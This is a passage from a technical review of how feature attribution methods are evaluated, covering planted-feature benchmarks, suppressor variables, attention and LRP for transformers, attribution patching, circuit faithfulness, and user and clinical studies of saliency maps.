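The expected share of 100% is also questionable for some artefacts. To tell whether someone has brightened a patch, a network may need to compare it with the rest of the photograph. The surrounding pixels would then affect the output, although they contain no information about the label on their own.

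Zhou and colleagues used the same idea on beer reviews. They assigned labels at random and changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is probably because the attention layer came after a recurrent network, which had already mixed information from neighbouring words. A high weight on the word after "the" could therefore still pass on information about the article. A user who read the weights as scores for individual words would be misled.

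Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. Nearly all of these models found the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label, and the models sometimes selected articles from the wrong half.

Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, plant special words in otherwise ordinary texts and have them determine the label by rules of varying difficulty, such as the presence of a single word or the order of two. They train a network on the altered data, confirm that it has learned the rule, and check whether each attribution method gives the planted words the highest scores. They compare four families of methods on BERT and LSTM networks and find that some of the most popular configurations do poorly even with the simplest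 shortcuts. Because no method is reliable throughout, they recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model.

Planting a feature does not establish the right answer if other features also predict the label. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compares a feature's scores between pairs of models for which it should matter to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues object that a network trained to recognise backgrounds could rely on the background alone, even if an object in the foreground also predicts the label, in which case the object should get no credit. Using random labels removes this ambiguity about which features the network relies on.

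### Finding a fault nobody has described

Adebayo and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether attributions could reveal several kinds of fault. They trained some networks on data with misleading backgrounds and others on data with wrong labels, and they re-initialised some layers of trained networks. The attributions could reveal reliance on the background but did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. The methods that modify backpropagation also failed to reveal the damage to the upper layers, as in the randomisation tests.

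The background result depends on an assumption about the right answer that Zhou and colleagues dispute. In these data, dogs and birds each had their own kind of background, and the network was accurate on backgrounds alone, so the experimenters inferred that a correct attribution should focus only on the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it was accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone and on both together. Accuracy on backgrounds alone therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the animals.

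The testers in this experiment also knew to look for the background. A developer usually doesn't know what is wrong, and may not even know that anything is. Adebayo and colleagues studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They again trained networks that demonstrably relied on a planted artefact, but assessed the explanations from the position of someone who didn't know about it.

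The explanations were ineffective under these conditions, especially when the artefact was hard to see, like a blurred background. A map can highlight the background without showing that the blur is the reason, so the viewer may assume that the network is using the scenery. Adebayo and colleagues also found false alarms, where attributions suggested that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. A developer who sees a suspicious map therefore needs to confirm the fault, for example by adding the suspected artefact to other images and rerunning the network.

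This weakens the case for using attributions to discover unknown faults, which is one of their main advertised uses. The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is consistent with this. They varied how visible the same artefacts were, and only SHAP with watermarks was consistently better at finding the more visible ones. Since people most need help with artefacts they cannot easily see, good results with a large watermark are of limited value.

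### Suppressor variables

So far, the disputes have been about what a particular network uses. There is also a case in which everyone knows exactly what the model computes and still disagrees about the correct attribution. Let $s$ be a signal that determines the label, and let $n$ be independent noise:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The best model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$, which returns $s$ exactly. Like the model in the earlier retraining example, it depends on a feature, here $x_2$, that by itself contains no information about the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The surroundings of the brightened patch are also suppressor variables.

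Suppose $s = 1$ and $n = 2$, so the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the methods described earlier give:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values | 3 | −2 |

Haufe and colleagues (2014) drew attention to this problem in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. In a brain recording, $x_2$ might be a sensor that picks up only noise. If a researcher uses a classifier to find the brain regions involved in a disease, a large weight on that sensor could lead them to the wrong region. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming and colleagues (2023) derived the scores that many popular methods give in a similar two-feature problem. Most gave the suppressor a non-zero score.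 They consider this an error because, on their view, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label.

Those who want to explain the model reply that if the second sensor fails and reads 0, the output changes from 1 to 3. An engineer who had been told that $x_2$ was unimportant would not expect this. The sensitivity axiom also requires a non-zero score for $x_2$ at the input $(0, 2)$, where only $x_2$ differs from the baseline and the output changes from 0 to −2. So no method can satisfy this axiom and always give the suppressor a score of 0.

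Haufe and colleagues suggest transforming the weights of a linear model into a pattern that shows how each feature varies with the model's output. If $s$ and $n$ both have variance 1, the covariance of $x_1$ with the output is 1 and that of $x_2$ is 0, so the pattern is $(1, 0)$, which correctly shows that the signal is in $x_1$. But the same calculation would give a score of 1 to a third feature $x_3 = s$ that the model ignores completely. The pattern describes the data, so an engineer cannot use it to find out which sensors the model needs.

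A different value function for Shapley values does not settle the matter either. The version that averages over the data matching the features present might seem to protect a suppressor from undeserved credit, since knowing $x_2$ does not help to predict $s$. If $s$ and $n$ are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected output given only $x_1 = 3$ is 1.5. Given only $x_2 = 2$, it is 0, and given both it is 1. The Shapley values are then

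$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.5 - 0) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1.25, \qquad a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0 - 0) + (1 - 1.5)\big] = -0.25$$

The suppressor still has a score, because knowing the noise corrects the estimate that $x_1$ gives on its own.

Under the definition of faithfulness used here, a method is right to credit $x_2$, because the model computes its output from $x_2$. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are right that people often draw conclusions about the world from such scores, and that these conclusions can be false. A benchmark that penalises credit for suppressors therefore tests whether a method can support those conclusions. Its results should not count as evidence that a method misdescribes the model.

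### From artificial tasks to ordinary models

Hesse and colleagues believe that their findings carry over well to real data, partly because several agree with earlier studies. But they recommend using their benchmark alongside tests on natural images, and methods can rank differently on different artificial benchmarks. Grad-CAM came last on CLEVR-XAI by both measures. On FunnyBirds with VGG16, it had the highest average of the methods that can be applied to all three networks, 0.86 compared with 0.85 for Integrated Gradients. With ResNet-50, Grad-CAM averaged 0.69 and Integrated Gradients 0.81. Since rankings can change this much between two artificial tasks, or between two networks on the same task, there is little reason to expect them to hold for a hospital's X-ray classifier.

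A test result is more likely to hold for other networks and images if we know its cause. Grad-CAM highlights both copies of a repeated object because it averages gradients over the whole image, and it will do the same on any network in which the two copies activate the same maps but only one affects the output. The high score of Integrated Gradients on CLEVR-XAI depends on a baseline that matches the grey background, so it is a poor guide to the method's performance on photographs.

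The planted features are also simpler than most of what an ordinary network learns. A watermark has a clear boundary and can be the only clue to the label. A network trained on photographs may combine fur, ears, grass and lighting, which provide partly the same information, so the correct scores are no longer obvious. A method that succeeds with a planted feature may therefore fail on such a network, but failure with an obvious planted feature is a good reason to be cautious about the method.

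Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use these tests to check an attribution method before explaining a real model with it. The developers can train another model with the same architecture on the same kind of data, plant a feature that it must use, and try the method on it. This shows whether the method can find that kind of feature under nearly the same conditions. The test works best when the developers can guess what kind of artefact their data might contain, and they can repeat it with several kinds, including faint ones.

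## Attribution in language models and how it is tested

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. An attribution method explains a single number, so anyone who wants to explain a written answer must first choose that number. Words are also awkward inputs, because removing one may leave a sentence that makes no sense. But researchers can check some attributions directly by replacing an internal part of the model during a run.

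### Choosing what to explain

A capable model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find out why the model chose "Mary" over "John", it is better to explain the difference between their logits than the logit of "Mary" alone, because some words in the prompt raise the logit of any name. Suppose "gave" adds 3 to both logits, while the second "John" adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 2 from the logit of "John". When the target is the logit of "Mary", "gave" scores 3 and the second "John" scores only 0.5, but when the target is the difference, they score 0 and 2.5.

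Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use this logit difference in *MIB*, a benchmark described below. They concede that no choice of metric is perfect, because the metric defines the task. The same is true of the altered prompt used for comparison. If that prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, the scores explain why the model prefers Mary to a random name.

For a longer answer, one can explain each token separately and treat the earlier ones as part of the input. But once the model has written "New", the token "York" may depend mostly on "New" and hardly on the user's question. Explaining the total log-probability of the answer avoids this problem, but it mixes the reasons for the content with the reasons for the grammar.

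The inputs are also discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. Gradient methods therefore work on the vectors that represent the tokens, and most points on the path used by Integrated Gradients do not correspond to any word. Removal tests such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete whole words. Deleting "good" from "the film was not good" leaves a fragment, while deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Swapping one name for another keeps the sentence grammatical, but the result applies only to that swap.

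### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are easy to use as attributions because the model computes them on every run, they are never negative, and they sum to one over the tokens. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights explain predictions by comparing them with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if such weights exist, it is hard to maintain that the original ones explain the prediction. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) applied similar tests to medical records and found only a modest correlation between attention and gradients in a recurrent network.

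Suppose an attention layer gives two words the weights 0.9 and 0.1, and both words carry the value 2. Any weights that sum to one would give the same output, 2, so the weights don't matter here, although the words do. One objection to searching for such alternative weights is that the trained model may be unable to produce them for that sentence. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) as clarifying the conditions under which attention can be informative.

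Two other problems are harder to answer. If the two words carry the values 1 and 9 instead, each contributes 0.9 to the output, although one has nine times the weight of the other. The weights are also the same for every output, since the logits of "Mary" and "John" come from the same run. Attention weights alone therefore cannot explain why the model preferred one name.

### How AttnLRP passes through attention

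One way to apply LRP to a transformer is to treat the attention weights as constants, as described earlier. You et al. call this version CP-LRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) also propagates relevance through the weights, which requires two new rules.

The output of attention is a sum of products, each an attention weight times a value. AttnLRP gives half of a product's relevance to each factor, so that nothing counts twice. A softmax turns attention logits $z_i$ into the weights $s_i$, and the rule for it is

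$$R(z_i) = z_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

Suppose two tokens have attention logits of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are 8 and 4, the output is $6 + 1 = 7$. If the output's relevance is also 7, the two values receive 3 and 0.5, and the two weights receive the same amounts. The first logit then gets $1.10 \times (3 - 0.75 \times 3.5) \approx 0.41$ and the second gets 0. If both values were equal, the first logit would also get 0, which is right because the weights would not affect the output.

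A bias term absorbs the other 3.09 points that went to the weights. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. The scores that reach the tokens therefore need not add up to the model's output.

The researchers tested the method by replacing tokens in order of their scores. They measured the area between two curves, one for replacing the lowest-scoring tokens first and one for replacing the highest-scoring tokens first. A larger area is better. They also gave the Mixtral model questions about a passage and checked whether the highest-scoring token was in the correct answer. Attention rollout, one of the methods they compared, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers.

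| Method | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, top token in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

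Attention rollout did worse than random on both LLaMa tests, which is further evidence against using attention weights alone. Weighting attention by gradients greatly improved the results, probably because gradients depend on the chosen output. AttnLRP did best in all three columns, and it needs about as much computation as one backward pass. The last column measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, because the model may also use words outside the answer. The first two columns have the same out-of-distribution problem as other removal tests.

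You et al. raise two objections. One is that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, a network that first computes $x_1 x_2$ gets scores of $(6, 6, 12)$, and one that first computes $x_2 x_3$ gets $(12, 6, 6)$. They confirmed this in two small networks without softmax that compute the same function, whose AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax stands between the two products and prevents this particular regrouping.

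Their other objection is that AttnLRP agrees poorly with leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion scores for single words. On short film reviews, AttnLRP's average correlation with leave-one-out for the BERT model was 0.22, compared with 0.52 for CP-LRP. On longer reviews the two methods were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. But leave-one-out is a questionable standard, because it gives low scores to words that can replace each other. In the paper's removal test on the longer reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14 and AttnLRP scored 6.36. AttnLRP's low agreement with leave-one-out may therefore partly reflect words that matter only as a group.

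### From words to internal parts

LRP computes a score for every neuron as it works backward to the input. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores on the small model Phi-1.5, which completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". They found a high-scoring neuron that responds to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store. This shows that the neurons affect the output, but amplifying the second neuron might have had the same result even with the first left on.

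Activation patching is a more controlled version of this experiment. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as the one about Mary and John and a copy with the names changed. The researcher then repeats the first run, but gives one component (an attention head, for example) the activation $a'$ that it had on the second prompt instead of its own activation $a$. If $M$ is the chosen target, such as a logit difference, the effect is

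$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$$

This takes one run per component and prompt, which is too many for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass:

$$\hat\Delta = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla M(a)$$

This is gradient times input for an internal activation, with the second prompt supplying the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula measures the change from $a$ to $a'$. It has the same saturation problem, so for the earlier function $M(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$ it misses the effect of replacing 2 with 0. The estimate can also be too large. Replacing 0.5 with 3 raises the output by 0.5, but the estimate is 2.5.

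Unlike most attributions, these estimates have a right answer that anyone with access to the model can measure. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, and they conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This doesn't follow, because an $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of about 0.52, and with so weak a correlation, an ordinary fitted line would have about this slope even if estimates and effects were equally large on average. They do show one clear case of overestimation, in which the output levelled off partway from one activation to the other.

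*AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why the estimate can miss an important component. Attention may be saturated, leaving its gradient close to zero, or large positive and negative effects may cancel. To address saturation, the paper recomputes the softmax exactly for patches to the vectors that determine the attention weights. To address cancellation, it randomly drops parts of the backward signal.

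### Corrections from 2026

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network after the patched component. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, they write

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Computing the first term takes one more backward pass. For $M(a) = a^2$, going from 1 to 2 raises the output by 3. The estimate is 2 and the correction is 1, so the corrected value is exact. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the estimate to get a score that flags unreliable estimates. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

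The flag can miss the worst cases because it uses the curvature only at the starting point. In the earlier example that goes from 0.5 to 3, the function is straight at 0.5, so the score is 0 and the estimate counts as reliable even though it is five times too large. Zhang and Wang assume a smooth function, which excludes this sharp bend, but a smooth curve that is nearly straight at first and then flattens would cause the same problem.

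Zhang, Zheng and Wang (October 2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the errors in attribution patching's estimates have the same sign for many components. They therefore measure a small sample of components exactly and add the median error to all the estimates they have not checked. If the sampled estimates are typically 0.2 too low, for example, every unchecked estimate goes up by 0.2. With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. The gains also held on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

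The error in a component's estimated effect also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. On a fact-completion task, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful account of how the components work together.

### Testing whole circuits with MIB

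MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, tests that joint question. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. To test one, the experimenters keep the circuit intact and give everything outside it the activations from a second prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

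If the empty circuit gives −1, the full model 3 and the circuit 2, its faithfulness is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues build circuits of ten sizes from each method's highest-scoring connections and average the distance from 1, so 0 is the best result. These are some of the results for the task with Mary and John and for a set of hard school science questions:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Science, Llama-3.1 |
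|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The version with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over five steps between the prompts, did best overall. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than its approximation on Qwen-2.5, perhaps partly because it is slow and Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for it. Exact patching also measures one connection at a time, so it can give redundant connections low scores, as leave-one-out does with redundant words, and a small circuit may leave them all out.

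The best methods also have an advantage because they compute their scores with the same kind of replacement that the test uses. When attribution patching used average activations instead, its result on GPT-2 worsened from 0.03 to 0.29. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a follow-up competition, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

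### Scores for sparse-autoencoder features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these responses. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original activations. Each number is a feature, which might be active mainly on words of praise. Another part of MIB swaps features between two runs and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. In those tests, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

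*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tests whether attributions identify the features that matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They trained two classifiers, called probes, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive; one was linear and the other was a small neural network. They then scored the features for each probe with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (with an average baseline).

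For 116 features that were active often enough, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each one in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They compared the sizes of the scores with the sizes of the effects (importance), and the signed scores with the signed effects (direction). These are the rank correlations:

| Probe and method | Importance | Direction |
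|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

After correction for multiple tests, the importance correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 were statistically significant, but no attribution method had a significant correlation for direction. On the neural network, the three methods agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than with the measured effects.

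The scores explain a probe, but the experiment measures GPT-2, which may use the features differently, so the modest correlations do not show that the methods misdescribe the probes. For the linear probe, the SHAP values are exact, so errors in them cannot be the cause of any mismatch with GPT-2.

The null result for direction can be explained more specifically by how the scores were averaged. For the linear probe, all three methods give feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $w_j$ is the probe's weight and $\mu_j$ is the feature's average over 100 background sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed then averaged this score over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset. The feature's averages over the two sets of sentences should be nearly equal, so the sign of their difference is largely a matter of chance. With a weight of 2 and averages of 0.51 and 0.50, the score is 0.02, and a slightly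 different background sample could make it −0.02. The probe's weights avoid this problem, and they did predict direction.

Scores for individual sentences also avoid the averaging. Among active features, these scores correlated weakly with the direction of the effect (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network).

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. They suggest this is because a deletion changes many features slightly. Another possible reason is that SHAP scored the edited sentence, in which the deleted word's features may be inactive and therefore close to their usual average.

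## Whether attributions help people

People use attributions for tasks such as catching a network's mistakes, and even a faithful map may not help them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's weights would be a faithful explanation that nobody could understand. An unfaithful map can still be persuasive. For example, Guided Backpropagation outlines the dog in a photograph for almost any class, so its map looks convincing whenever the network predicts "dog".

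*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people read heatmaps that are faithful by design. BagNet is an image classifier that computes one heatmap per class, adds up the values in each and predicts the class with the largest sum. Participants saw its heatmaps for four bird species and had to say which species it had predicted, so they only needed to find the heatmap with the most red and least blue. They succeeded 50% of the time when BagNet had identified the bird correctly and 30% when it had not, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

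Researchers mostly test usefulness in one of these ways:

- In a simulation study, participants look at some of a model's predictions and then try to predict its output on new inputs.
- In an error-detection study, they see a prediction and judge whether it is correct.
- In an assisted-task study, they do a job such as grading tumours, with and without the map.

A study of whether attribution maps help people should give the comparison group everything except the map. If doctors with a prediction and a map do better than doctors with neither, the prediction alone may explain the difference.

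### Learning to predict a network

Colin and colleagues ran a simulation study with online crowd workers, and their main results come from the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three sessions, participants saw five images with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones. Most groups also saw maps with the first five images. Nobody saw maps during the test, because a map can reveal the answer. If a method tinted an image red whenever the network predicted "wolf", participants would score perfectly without learning how the network works.

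One control group saw no maps. Another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching regions without using the network, in case simply having a map made people pay more attention. Each group had about 30 people.

The study used three pairs of classes. The first network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another classified leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The last was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the husky, wolf and fox images were ones the network had got wrong, so knowing the animals was little help. These are the participants' accuracies, averaged over the three sessions:

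| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching regions | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave statistically significant gains on the huskies and wolves, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues also conclude from the second control group that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but on the leaves that group did slightly better than the group without maps.

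They favour the explanation that, for the foxes, a map marks a region without showing which of its features matters. If it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, a viewer still doesn't know whether the network is responding to their length, shape or colour. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart, so marking the background is enough. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. But this correlation combines six methods on only three datasets, which also differ in other ways. Another possible explanation is that the network's mistakes about foxes follow no rule that people could learn from 15 examples.

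Fel concluded in his thesis that attribution maps are enough to identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. Even in simple settings, maps may help only when the bias is visible, since Adebayo and colleagues found them ineffective for artefacts that were hard to see.

### Catching wrong predictions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject a network's labels. A control group saw only the photograph, the label and the network's confidence, and four other groups also saw one kind of explanation each. Two of these groups saw attributions, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the regions that most raise the class score. A third saw maps from a salient-object detector that had no access to the classifier, and a fourth saw the three most similar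 training images from the predicted class.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These accuracies are for a deliberately difficult set of images. The network had mislabelled two thirds of them, half of those because the experimenters had altered the photographs to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would be right about 67% of the time, which is more often than any of the groups was on dog breeds. A group's accuracy here therefore depends partly on how readily its members reject labels.

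Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions. On ImageNet, accepting the network's label whenever its confidence passed a threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8%. The salient-object maps were among the heatmaps that helped, possibly because they made the object easier to find, so at least some of the benefit did not depend on explaining the classifier.

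On the dog breeds, people did worse than the confidence threshold alone, whether or not they saw heatmaps. The paper's abstract presents the heatmap groups' result as harm from the maps, but it is fairer to compare the groups of people with each other. In the table above, people shown Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people shown no explanation, while people shown Grad-CAM maps did not.

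HIVE covered 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps for bird images, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong predictions. The maps did little to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but the study had no group without explanations, so people may have been just as trusting without them. The researchers left out this group because they had hidden the class names, so participants without an explanation would have had nothing to judge.

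In another task, participants saw four possible classes, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. The maps may not be at fault for the low score, because a faithful map shows the network's evidence for a class, and that evidence may be misleading when the network is wrong. When asked which class the network had predicted, participants were right 53.6% of the time on images the network got wrong.

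Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, or 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Researchers would need fewer participants if an automatic score could predict which maps help people. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on each image with three scores for how well the map matched a box drawn around the object, and found at most weak correlations. These were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dogs and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between such scores and participants' confidence.

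The correlations in the first study would probably have been low even for a good score. Each group had about 30 people, who each judged 30 of the 450 images, so only about two people judged each image with a given kind of map. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer averages 80% and varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points. With two answers per image, even a perfect predictor of that chance would correlate at only about 0.5 with the observed accuracy. The analysis also used only images the network had labelled correctly, so it could not show whether the scores predict how well people catch errors.

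These scores measure plausibility more than faithfulness. Colin and colleagues tested a removal score, Deletion, and found that its relationship with usefulness was weak and possibly negative. They conclude that too much focus on faithfulness may make explanations less useful. But Deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness, because removing parts of an input can make it unusual, which can itself lower the output. The result is a good reason not to choose a map for users by its Deletion score, but it doesn't show that faithfulness is unhelpful.

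### Studies with clinicians

Doctors know what to look for in a scan, so they might get more from a map than crowd workers do. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images, 37 of them on attributions. Of the 51 studies, 33 involved 10 or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

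Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured diagnostic decisions, the review counts 23 as positive. This overstates the evidence for explanations, because some of the gains come from the AI's predictions. One example the review gives of a positive result is a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each assessed 25 brain scans:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
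| AI prediction and SmoothGrad map | 88.5% |

The map added 0.8 points, or about 7 of 875 decisions, which was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons saw the map last, so this gain would include any benefit from looking at the scans again. Thirty-one percent of the decisions they changed because of the map were wrong.

A 2025 study by Rezaeian and colleagues, which the review also rates as having a low risk of bias, had a worse result. 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer using an AI that gave increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Their diagnoses were less accurate with the more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI support, and they found those explanations harder to understand. Their trust in the AI did not change.

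Explanations can also help when the AI is right and do harm when it is wrong. The RSNA, a society of radiologists, reports a study of physicians who received either local explanations, which concern the particular image, or global ones, which concern how the system works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% and 26.1% accurate. These figures imply that local explanations give higher overall accuracy if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. But both groups usually followed the AI when it was wrong, and the figures do not show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

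Some of the most impressive gains come from studies with weak designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Since the heatmaps always came second, familiarity with the images could explain both improvements.

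The largest recent trial used text instead of images. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 lay people to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved their performance. This is encouraging for explanations of text, but lay people reading reports do a very different task from radiologists reading scans.

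### Why a map may fail to help

Sometimes the map lacks the information the user needs. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) tested maps from three methods at three sites, without human readers. A map's overlap with the boxes annotators had drawn was not reliable evidence that the diagnosis was correct. If a map contains no sign of an error, a better display will not help a radiologist find the error.

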